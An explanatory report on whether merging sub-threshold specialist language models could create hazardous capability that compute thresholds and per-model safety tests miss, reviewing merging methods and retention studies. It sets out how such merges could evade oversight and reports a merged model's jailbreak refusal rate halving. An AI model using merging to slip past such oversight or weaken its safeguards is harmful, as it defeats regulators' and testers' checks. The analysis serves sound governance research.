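# Combining narrow specialist AI models into broad hazardous capability through merging

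## What is the worry about combining specialist models?

Combining AI models means building one model, or one working system, from several existing ones that different developers may have trained for different purposes. The practice is common because it takes few resources. In *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe merging as a way to get a model with several capabilities without the original training data or heavy computation. They add that public repositories make it easy to find well-trained expert models. Most people who combine models want something harmless, such as a chatbot that is good at both mathematics and a second language.

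The worry is that governments and companies could miss a dangerous model made by merging specialist models. Some rules apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computation, and safety testers usually examine one model at a time. Several specialist models could each fall under the computation limit and look harmless on their own. Someone might then be able to merge them into a model with enough combined skill to help a person cause severe harm.

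### Base models, specialists and training compute

A modern language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that set how strongly signals pass from one part of the network to the next. Large models have billions of these numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of text to produce a base model with broad abilities. In a later stage, usually called fine-tuning, further training on narrower material, such as mathematics problems or computer code, turns the base model into a specialist.

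Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The standard unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken it to the distance a car has travelled; how fast the chips run is a separate matter. For ordinary language models a common approximation is

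C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes out at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Why regulators count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Regulators want to reach the most capable models, and they use compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. Pistillo and colleagues also list practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Testing for dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but it requires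 a finished model. Pistillo and colleagues concede that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms could sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs. They would use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The Act then classifies the model as having "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and mitigate the risks. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. When the European Commission (2025) set that lower threshold, it called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the most suitable one at present. The Commission may adjust the 10^25 threshold, and it may also designate a model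 below it as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

These obligations became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The threshold is less settled. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

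In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher, 10^26 operations. It comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but state laws still use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share this threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and both count the operations spent on later fine-tuning as well as on the original training. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its threshold as 10^26 too, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

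The federal government has no equivalent statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the June 2026 executive order as creating only a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release. The state thresholds may not last. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft bill that would override state AI laws.

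Doubts about using compute as a proxy for risk are older and broader than the argument about combining models. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, objected that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models with worrying capabilities if developers found more efficient ways to train them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's legislators included a similar concern in the findings of the successor law, *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, observes that models increasingly build on each other's outputs and that many firms combine several in one product. It expects compute thresholds to become a poor proxy for risk before long.

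If efficient training alone can make a small model dangerous, thresholds have a problem even if nobody combines models. Anyone who argues that combining models is a further worry has to show that it adds to this problem.

### The argument in four premises

The argument is easier to test in parts. Call any model that goes into a combination a parent. The premises are then:

1. Each specialist's training compute falls below the threshold.
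2. Each specialist passes its own hazard assessment, meaning a test of whether the model would materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons.
3. Combining the specialists preserves their skills.
4. The joined skills permit a harm that no parent could support.

The argument depends on all four being true. If they are, merging can produce a dangerous model from parents that neither the threshold nor the assessments flagged.

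Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that in April 2025 only about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only two with more than 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the first threshold and 81 above the second. Even then, the great majority of models will be below both thresholds, and very probably so will most of the specialists that people combine. The dispute is over how to account for the combined model, and the Commission's guidelines already count the compute used to train the models whose weights are merged.

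Premise 2 depends on what the testers look for and how hard they try to find it. The relevant evidence comes from testing the same models before and after combining them.

Most of the experiments test premise 3, and whether it holds may depend on how the models are combined. Weight merging computes one model's parameters from those of several models, usually as a weighted average. Routing keeps the specialists intact and adds a router that selects which one handles each query or token. Distillation trains a new student model to imitate the outputs of one or more teachers. For all three methods, researchers can measure retention, which is the combined model's score in a domain divided by the score of that domain's specialist. A retention of 1 would mean that nothing was lost. There is reason for caution about weight merging, since Yang and colleagues list as one of the field's open problems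 a gap between merged models and separate experts that widens as the number of tasks grows.

Premise 4 needs a standard for harm. One option is the Illinois law's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model, for example, gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Researchers do not publish demonstrations of that kind, so the available evidence is indirect. It consists of comparisons between combined models and their strongest parent, and tests on harmless tasks that require several skills at once.

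Premise 4 also faces an objection that no benchmark settles. Someone with two specialist models can consult each in turn and pass answers between them by hand, so combining the models adds danger only to the extent that a single model with both skills does better than that person would. The gain could be large for someone who understands neither field and would not know what to pass on, but close to nothing for an expert.

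Premises 2 and 4 are also in tension. Stronger parents make premise 4 more plausible, because there is more skill to combine, but they make premise 2 less plausible, because a stronger parent is more likely to fail its own assessment. The argument needs parents that are weak enough to pass individually but strong enough to be dangerous together, and that range may be narrow.

### Breadth and depth

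Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "more capable". A combined model gains breadth if it reaches a useful test score, say 70 out of 100, in more domains than any of its parents does. It gains depth in a domain if it scores higher on that domain's test than every parent.

Some invented scores show how far apart these can be.

| Model | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
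| Parent A | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Parent B | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Combined, breadth only | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Combined, breadth and depth | 85 | 72 | 78.5 |

The third model is worse than each parent at that parent's speciality, but its average score is 17 points higher than either parent's. A report that it "outperforms its parents" would therefore be true but could easily mislead. Readers need to know whether the model was compared with the parents' averages or with the best parent on each test.

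Whether breadth or depth matters depends on the harm. If a task needs a score of 70 in both domains, neither parent can do it, but the breadth-only model can, even though it is no better than the better parent in either domain. If a task needs 85 in domain 1, neither the parents nor the breadth-only model can do it, and a merged model would need a gain in depth. The objection that merging rarely makes a model better than its best parent therefore applies only to depth, and merging could still be hazardous through breadth alone.

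However, the worry holds only under certain conditions. The breadth-only model retains 90% of specialist performance in each domain. If it retained only 80%, it would score 64 in both and fail the task. A model that scores adequately on two separate tests may also still be unable to use both skills within one piece of work, which this type of harm would require.

### How narrow is a specialist?

Some AI models are narrow specialists in the literal sense that they do only one thing. The Commission's guidelines give examples of models that only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, and do not count them as general-purpose models even when their training took 10^24 FLOP. The Illinois law likewise covers only "foundation models", which it defines as trained on broad data and designed for general output.

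Most specialists in the merging literature start from a broad base model and keep much of what it could do. A mathematics specialist made from a general language model can usually still write a letter or answer a history question, though perhaps somewhat worse than before. EU guidance partly reflects this. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider in their own right only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning for a single domain typically takes far less.

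This changes the invented numbers. If both parents inherit a fair general ability from their base, their weaker scores might be 60 instead of 30. Each parent then averages 70, and the breadth-only model, at 72, is only slightly ahead. The step from 60 to 72 could still matter for a task that needs 70. But a tester who examined the parents outside their specialities would have seen the 60 and could judge how little margin was left, so premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it first looks. The shared base also weakens the idea that several separate compute budgets add up, because most of the operations behind each specialist may be the same ones, performed once.

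Specialists that really are narrow pose a different problem. Simple averaging requires parent models with the same architecture, and it tends to work when they come from the same pretrained model. Yang and colleagues note that averaging unrelated models often gives unacceptably poor results unless someone first aligns or converts them. A chess engine and a speech transcriber, for example, have no common set of parameters to average. The closer the parents are to separate, single-purpose experts, the more combining them depends on routing or distillation.

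## How does merging weights put several skills into one model?

A model's weights are a long list of numbers. Two specialists made from the same base model have lists of the same length and order, so a short program can combine them entry by entry with no further training. Merging usually starts by subtracting the base model's weights from each specialist's. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference the task vector and showed that adding several task vectors to a base model could produce a model with several skills.

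### Averages and sums

Write W_0 for the parameters of the base model and W_i for those of specialist i. The task vector of that specialist is

τ_i = W_i − W_0.

A task vector has one entry per parameter. The entry is positive if fine-tuning raised the parameter, negative if fine-tuning lowered it, and close to zero if fine-tuning barely changed it.

The oldest way to merge n specialists is linear averaging:

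W_merged = (W_1 + W_2 + … + W_n) / n.

Since each W_i equals W_0 + τ_i, this is the same as

W_merged = W_0 + (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n) / n.

The second form shows a weakness of averaging, which is that each specialist contributes only one nth of what it learned. Task arithmetic replaces the fixed fraction with an adjustable number λ:

W_merged = W_0 + λ (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n).

The person merging the models tries several values of λ and keeps the one that scores best on held-out examples. Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average.

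Merging two specialist models of 70 billion parameters each takes well under 10^12 operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train their base model. Nearly all the compute behind a merged model therefore went into training the models it combines.

### An example with three parameters

Suppose a model has only three parameters, and training it into two specialists, A and B, changes them as shown in the first two rows below. The numbers are invented.

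| Change from the base model | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Specialist B | +0.60 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Linear average | +0.60 | +0.41 | +0.05 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | +1.20 | +0.82 | +0.10 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Both specialists made the same change to parameter 1, so averaging keeps the full change. Parameter 2 mattered for A but hardly for B, so averaging cuts A's change to about half. With ten specialists, it would shrink to about a tenth. The specialists changed parameter 3 in opposite directions, so their changes nearly cancel out.

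A larger λ helps only partly, because no single value corrects all three parameters. At λ = 1, parameter 2 is back near the value A needs, but parameter 1 has moved twice as far as it did in either specialist, and parameter 3 is still close to its starting value.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method for these two problems, which they call interference from redundant values and interference from sign disagreement. TIES has three steps:

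1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute size (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each parameter, add up the trimmed entries of all the specialists and take the sign of the total, s = sign(τ_1 + … + τ_n).
3. Average what agrees. Let A be the set of specialists whose entry has the sign s, and let m be their number. The merged change is τ_merged = (1/m) × (sum of τ_i over the specialists in A).

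The merged model is then W_0 + λ τ_merged. In the example, suppose trimming removes only B's +0.02. A is now the only specialist with an entry for parameter 2, so the merge keeps its full change. On parameter 3 the total is +0.10, so the elected sign is positive and the merge keeps only A's +0.50.

The conflict on parameter 3 remains, however, because TIES settles it in favour of A and moves the parameter the wrong way for B's skill. The result also depends on the divisor. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) writes TIES with a division by n instead of m. With that divisor, parameters 2 and 3 would change by only +0.40 and +0.25, and dilution would return unless a larger λ made up for it.

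There is good evidence that real specialists look something like this. Yadav and colleagues took eleven specialist models and reset all but the largest 20% of each one's fine-tuning changes to the base model's values. Average performance barely changed, so most of the changes can be dropped. Performance collapsed when they flipped the signs of the largest changes, but flipping the signs of the small ones had little effect. They also found sign conflicts when merging as few as two models, and more with each model added.

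The most telling TIES experiment used signs that would not normally be available when merging models. The researchers trained a single model on all eleven tasks, recorded the direction in which each parameter moved, and used those directions instead of the ones TIES elects. This raised the merged model's average score from 66.4 to 72.0, compared with 71.4 for the separate specialists on their own tasks and 73.1 for the jointly trained model. Much of the skill lost in a merge is therefore still present in the specialists. The difficulty is knowing which direction to move each parameter, which in this experiment required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

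### Why adding changes can add skills

It is not obvious that adding up lists of numbers should add up abilities. Part of the explanation comes from how training works. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. If specialist i took exactly one such step from the base, using all its training data and a step size η, its task vector would be

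τ_i = −η ∇L_i(W_0),

where ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on task i. Adding the task vectors of two specialists gives

τ_1 + τ_2 = −η ∇(L_1 + L_2)(W_0).

If two specialists each take one gradient step from the same base model, the sum of their weight changes is the step a single model would have taken if it had trained on both tasks at once. Crisostomi (2026) sets out this argument and its limits in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis at Sapienza University of Rome. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. After the first step, the specialists have different weights, so each computes its gradient at a different point, and the sum drifts away from what joint training would have produced. The error depends on the square of the step size and on how sharply the loss curves. Task arithmetic therefore approximates joint training, and it should work best when the specialists' weights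 are still close to the base model's.

Measurements on finished specialists fit this picture reasonably well. Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors of eight image classifiers and found that most pairs were nearly at right angles, so moving a model along one vector barely moves it along the other. They suggest, but don't prove, that this is why adding the vectors causes so little interference. Models made by adding two of them kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The vectors overlapped more when the tasks were related, such as when both involved reading digits or both involved classifying satellite photographs.

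*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when a model has received two task vectors, the signals in each layer are approximately the sum of those in two models that have received one each. Yang and colleagues describe a stricter condition from earlier work, called weight disentanglement, under which each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own kind of input. Two specialists that fully met this condition could share one set of parameters without either performing worse, but ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee it.

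### Why the parents need a common base

An average of two models lies at the midpoint of the straight line between them. Other points on that line have the form

W(t) = (1 − t) W_A + t W_B, with t between 0 and 1.

Whether the midpoint is any good depends on what the loss does along the way. The standard measure is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines for two models of similar loss as

max over t of L(W(t)) − ½ (L(W_A) + L(W_B)).

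If the barrier is near zero, every model on the straight line between the two original models works well. Researchers picture the two as lying in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If the barrier is high, the average of the two is likely to be useless, even though both originals work well.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested when barriers appear. They trained pairs of image-recognition networks on the same material, which included photographs, quick drawings and chest X-rays. Some pairs started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and others started from random numbers. The pretrained pairs showed no barrier, but the randomly started pairs showed clear ones, even when both networks began from identical random numbers. On clip-art images, the randomly started networks also ended up more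 than four times as far apart in parameter space as the pretrained ones (822 against 178). So a common starting point is not enough, and pretraining seems to put later versions in one basin. Because both networks in each pair were learning the same task, the experiment shows that such models are compatible but not that different skills will combine.

Unrelated models merge badly largely because their units are ordered differently. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, suppose a layer has two units whose outputs the network adds together, with incoming weights 3 and −1 in model A and −1 and 3 in model B. The two models compute the same function, but their average has weights 1 and 1 and computes a different one. In a real network, the unit that responds to some feature in one model may be anywhere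 in the same layer of another, so averaging by position mixes unrelated parameters. Pretraining largely determines what each unit does, and fine-tuning mostly preserves that arrangement.

Crisostomi reports that averaging five networks trained on the same ten-category image task from different random starts gave 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Reordering the units so that they lined up, then correcting the signal strength in the merged network, raised accuracy to 69% for one architecture. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) made this kind of alignment well known, although its method could not find straight paths without a rise in loss between networks early in their training. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths typically require either shared early training or realignment.

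Merging large language models nearly always relies on their shared training, and many suitable models are available. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face that were derived from a single small language model, BERT-base.

Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that specialists will merge well. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) cautions that models fine-tuned from one starting point may end up in different basins. How the models are fine-tuned also matters. Ilharco and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, which means larger steps, damaged merged models sooner than the specialists themselves.

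### Why better specialists can make a worse merge

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) varied how long specialist models trained to test whether better specialists produce a better merged model. Their main language experiment used T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, and seven tasks such as answering questions and recognising paraphrases. For each task, they trained specialists for a range of lengths, from 2 steps to 2,048. They then merged the seven specialists of each length by seven methods.

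When training was extended from 256 to 2,048 steps, the specialists' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged models' accuracy fell by at least 2.4 percentage points under six of the seven merging methods. It fell from 73.7% to 70.1% with task arithmetic and from 75.7% to 72.2% with TIES. Task arithmetic with specialists trained for 256 steps beat TIES with specialists trained for 2,048 steps, so the length of training mattered more here than the choice between the two methods.

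Only plain averaging held steady, at about 65% from 1,024 to 2,048 steps, but it scored below the other methods throughout. A plausible reason is that averaging seven models shrinks every change to a seventh of its size, and longer training offsets some of that dilution by making the changes larger.

Horoi and colleagues trace the decline to what specialists learn late in training. In a parallel experiment with image classifiers, the hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss after the first 100 steps. They measured memorisation as the difference in a model's confidence on an example when it was trained with and without that example. For hard examples, this difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, while for easy ones it never exceeded 0.01. Merging then undid much of this late learning. The hardest 30% of examples made up over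 half of those that a specialist had classified correctly and the merged model got wrong.

This part of the account is convincing, but the last link, from memorisation to conflicting parameters, is weaker. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of parameters with conflicting signs rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%, and the overlap between the parameters that mattered most to different tasks rose from 28.8% to 29.5%. The size of the disagreements grew much more, with the variance of the changes across tasks increasing more than sixfold. Longer training seems mainly to worsen existing conflicts rather than create new ones, as one would expect from the gradient argument. Leaving the hard examples out of the training data made the merged models worse, so those examples are not simply noise.

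Strong specialists can merge well if their training stops early enough. When Horoi and colleagues stopped training each specialist once its accuracy on held-back examples levelled off, after 485 steps on average, the specialists reached 82.3%, as good as those trained for 2,048 steps. Their TIES merge scored 76.9%, nearly five points higher than the merge of the longer-trained specialists. The extra training had made the merge worse without improving the specialists. A specialist's own score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will merge, though other measurements of the specialists might predict more.

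The same pattern appeared in T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. It was worse for specialists made with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the base model and training a small add-on. With LoRA, the TIES merges of language specialists lost 9.9 points from their peak. All these models are small by current standards, and their tasks mostly have short, fixed answers. Developers also merge much larger models, as the AI company Cohere did in work that Hitit and colleagues cite, and the effect may be larger or smaller in those models.

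The experiment also shows a problem with retention as a measure. For task arithmetic, average retention fell from about 0.94 at 256 steps to 0.86 at 2,048, which reflects a real loss. But Horoi and colleagues decline to use such ratios when the parents themselves vary, and they give a hypothetical example. Specialists that have barely trained might score 60% each and merge into a model that also scores about 60%, for a retention of 1. Well-trained specialists that score 90% might merge into a model that scores 85%, which is far more capable even though its retention is only 0.94.

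## How much of each specialist's skill survives a merge?

Published merges have kept anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the specialists' performance. Much of this variation comes from how much training the parent models shared and how much work developers did to make them compatible. The best results matter most for premise 3, that combining specialists preserves their skills, because one well-documented success is enough to show that weight merging can preserve them.

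### A commercial model built by merging

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) documents the best such case, a 111-billion-parameter language model of the same name, designed for business use in 23 languages. Starting from one instruction-following model, separate teams trained six specialists, one each for code, mathematics, safety, multilingual work, answering questions from supplied documents, and general tasks with long texts. Cohere merged these six, which had learned from example answers, then trained six more specialists from the merged model and merged those too. The second six learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, or from automatic checks such as whether a program runs correctly.

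Both merges were weighted averages, with the six weights adding up to 1. Cohere also tried more elaborate methods, including task vectors, and found no significant improvement. On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists, a retention of about 0.98. The great majority of metrics stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and a few improved. Document-based question answering and general performance survived best, and code least well.

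That is strong evidence for premise 3, because the model is large, the skills are commercially useful, and Cohere tracked about 500 metrics during development. But Cohere had also set up nearly everything to help the merge succeed.

By leaving out one specialist at a time and seeing what improved, Cohere discovered that some specialists damaged others in the merge. The teams therefore added a small amount of data from other domains to every specialist's training. Even small differences in the style or formatting of this shared data could cause similar damage, and Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. The mathematics team also found that its strongest reasoning models sometimes made the overall merge worse, so it picked candidates partly by how they behaved in trial merges. Horoi and colleagues saw much the same in far smaller models.

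Choosing the weights was also difficult. Giving a specialist more weight usually helped its own domain, but Cohere's staff couldn't easily predict how much it would hurt the other five, so they searched by hand and by trying small variations on the best candidate so far. Each merge took little compute, but evaluating it took a lot. At this size, however, large changes in the weights moved a domain's score by only 2 to 3%, and very few candidates failed badly in any domain.

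Finally, Cohere trained the merged model for a small number of further steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than in the main fine-tuning. This brought many metrics to or above the specialists' level. The company then spent a longer "polishing" stage on style and human preferences. In human raters' blind comparisons of code answers, the merged model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 30.0% before polishing to 46.8% after it. The 1.8% figure predates this work, so polishing cannot explain it. Still, a merged model can have more skill than is apparent at first, and a little training can bring some of it out.

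The two-stage design probably also helped. Every specialist in the second merge had started from a model that already combined all six skills, so each stood to lose less of its skill than it would have in a first merge.

A small average drop can hide large differences between benchmarks, as Cohere's code results show. The finished model scored 55.7 at translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, against 64.6 for the code specialist, a retention of 0.86. On one set of database queries, it scored 79.5 against the specialist's 85.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, it beat the specialist by 26.8 to 23.4. The finished model was trained further after the merge, so these scores reflect the effects of both merging and later training.

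### The parents' shared training matters most

Cohere was building a product, so it could not vary one condition at a time. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *MergeBench*. They took four open models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, each in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version, which its developer had trained further to follow requests. From each of these eight base models, they made five specialists, in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They then merged each set of five using eight methods and calculated average retention.

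The table gives retention in per cent for plain averaging and for Localize-and-Stitch, the method with the best overall score.

| Base model | Pretrained, plain average | Pretrained, Localize-and-Stitch | Instruction-tuned, plain average | Instruction-tuned, Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 66.4 | 76.8 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 57.0 | 74.6 | 94.4 | 96.1 |
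| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 81.1 | 91.7 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 89.4 | 92.7 | 98.3 | 100.1 |

Across all eight base models, plain averaging kept 83.1% of the specialists' skill and Localize-and-Stitch kept 89.7%. The choice of base model mattered much more than the choice of merging method. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, plain averaging kept 57.0% for specialists built from the pretrained version and 94.4% for those built from the instruction-tuned version. He et al. suggest that instruction tuning gives the specialists a longer shared history, which leaves them closer together in parameter space. That fits the account of merging as approximate joint training, which works best when the specialists are close together.

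Localize-and-Stitch looks for the parameters that carry each specialist's skill and copies only the changes to those parameters onto the base model. The result is a single model with no separate parts for each task. The method needs a sample of every specialist's training data, but a version that works without this data scored almost as well, at 89.1%.

In this experiment, one model trained on all five kinds of data at once generally beat the merges on those five domains, although the merges kept more of the base model's general knowledge. Training five specialists costs about as much as training that one model, so merging saves little if a single developer has all the data.

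*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the belief that larger models merge more easily. Its experiments used four sizes of Google's PaLM-2, now an old model, and merged up to eight specialists at a time. These are the retention figures for a plain average of eight specialists.

| Specialists' base | 1 billion | 8 billion | 24 billion | 64 billion |
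|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The largest models merged best, though results did not improve steadily with size. Plain averaging dipped at 24 billion parameters, where task arithmetic kept 0.92 of the instruction-tuned specialists' performance. At 64 billion with instruction tuning, all four methods in the study scored 0.93. This is consistent with Cohere's experience that elaborate merging methods add little in a large model.

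Here too, whether the base model was instruction-tuned mattered more than its size. Specialists from the smallest instruction-tuned model retained more of their skill than specialists from the largest pretrained one, 0.83 against 0.67. The researchers had removed the test tasks from the instruction-tuning data, so direct practice on those tasks does not explain the difference. But the tasks were simple, such as judging whether a review is positive or summarising a news story, so good retention on them is weak evidence about expert-level work.

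Merged models also tend to retain less of each specialist's skill when more specialists are combined. With the smallest pretrained model, a plain average of two specialists kept 63% of their performance, but an average of eight kept only 26%. With the largest instruction-tuned model, the figure fell from 97% to 93%. A dangerous combination might need only two or three specialists, so the results for eight may overstate how much skill it would lose.

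### How much of the training gain survives

Retention can be high even when a merge has learned nothing from the specialist. If the base model scores 40 and the specialist 42, a merge that still scores 40 has a retention of 0.95. *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores needed to correct for this. Its experiments follow the MergeBench design, with five specialists built from the pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama, the base model on which plain averaging had done worst.

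The merging method ESM runs 32 unlabelled examples per task through each specialist and records how fine-tuning has shifted the outputs of every layer. Most of the shift lies in a few directions. ESM keeps those, discards the rest, and adjusts what remains so that the specialists overlap less. Each weak direction has little effect by itself, but the weak directions of several specialists add up to substantial interference. Keeping them lowered the average score from 45.4 to 41.9.

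ESM produces one fixed set of weights. An extended version, ESM++, also stores a compact correction for each specialist and uses a router to select among the corrections at every layer, based on the input. This makes it a hybrid of merging and routing.

| Domain | Base model | Specialist | Plain average | ESM | ESM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.45 | 53.52 | 13.71 | 43.30 | 47.56 |
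| Mathematics | 30.25 | 60.27 | 41.93 | 54.13 | 60.73 |
| Multilingual | 40.73 | 41.64 | 42.25 | 41.33 | 41.92 |
| Coding | 27.17 | 44.62 | 37.22 | 40.19 | 42.00 |
| Safety | 19.87 | 42.23 | 31.21 | 47.96 | 45.87 |
| Average | 25.69 | 48.46 | 33.26 | 45.38 | 47.61 |

The headline result is ESM++'s score of 47.61, which is 98% of the specialists' 48.46. ESM had the best score for a single set of merged weights, at 45.38 (94%), while the plain average scored 33.26 (69%).

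Plain averaging looks much worse when measured by how much of the gain over the base model it keeps. Fine-tuning added 22.77 points to the average score, and plain averaging kept 7.57 of them, or one third. In instruction following, it kept about 3 of 43 points. Most of the 69% for plain averaging is therefore ability that the base model already had. ESM kept 86% of the total gain and ESM++ kept 96%, so both do well on either measure.

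The multilingual row provides almost no evidence that merging preserves skills. Every method appeared to preserve the multilingual skill, but the specialist was less than one point better than the base model, so there was little to lose. The same problem may inflate retention scores for the instruction-tuned models in MergeBench, which can already do part of what their specialists learn. High retention there could mean either that merging worked or that the specialists had gained little over the base model.

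No ranking of methods seems settled. On this base model, He and colleagues found Localize-and-Stitch slightly ahead of task arithmetic, at 74.6% against 72.9%, but Li and colleagues found it well behind, with an average score of 35.19 against 42.12. Differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence until other teams reproduce them.

### Losses that an average hides

Performance on a task that needs two skills depends on the weaker one, so the figure to look for is the merged model's score in its worst domain. *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting it. The paper merges public specialists trained by reinforcement learning and compares the merged model in each domain with the best parent for that domain. Its method splits each task vector into its strongest direction and a remainder. It builds the merge mainly from the remainders, which combine more smoothly,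 and adds back the strongest directions only to the extent that the parents agree on them.

| Base model of the parents | Method | Mean retention | Worst-domain retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Best competing method | 0.923 | 0.862 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | ResMerge | 0.982 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Best competing method | 0.948 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ResMerge | 0.979 | 0.916 |
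| Qwen3-4B-Base | Best competing method | 0.886 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | ResMerge | 0.920 | 0.817 |

All three base models come from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the second group, worst-domain retention was 0.832 with TIES, the best competing method, and 0.916 with ResMerge. Mean retention was 0.948 for TIES and 0.979 for ResMerge, which alone would make the methods look nearly equal. In the invented example of a task that needs 70 points in both domains, a model with 90% retention succeeded and one with 80% failed. The measured worst-domain values fall on both sides of the line between success and failure in that example.

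Even the ratio of 0.832 understates the loss in reasoning, which the researchers tested with 198 graduate-level science questions. The best parent scored 30.13, the TIES merge 25.08 and the base model 23.23. Guessing would score about 25, since each question has four options. The TIES merge therefore lost nearly all of the parent's small advantage over chance, and ResMerge, at 27.61, recovered about half of it. The parent and the TIES merge differ by only about ten questions, so some of the gap may be noise.

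Losses can also vary within a domain. Sun and colleagues merged three specialists trained on example answers, in tool use, coding and mathematics. Using task arithmetic, they produced a model with a higher overall average score than any of the three. On MATH500, a broad set of problems, the merged model scored 75.0 against the mathematics specialist's 69.6. But on the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, it solved 6 of 30 problems (20.00%), while the specialist solved 14 (46.67%). We would expect this pattern from Horoi and colleagues' finding that merging mostly undoes what specialists learn from hard examples.

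The safety scores in the Llama experiment show a similar split. ESM's safety average was higher than the specialist's (47.96 against 42.23), but the refusal rate on prompts that try to talk a model out of its safeguards fell by more than half, from 80.33% to 37.33%. Improvements on other safety tests outweighed this drop, so a domain average can rise despite a large loss in one behaviour.

### Parents from unconnected developers

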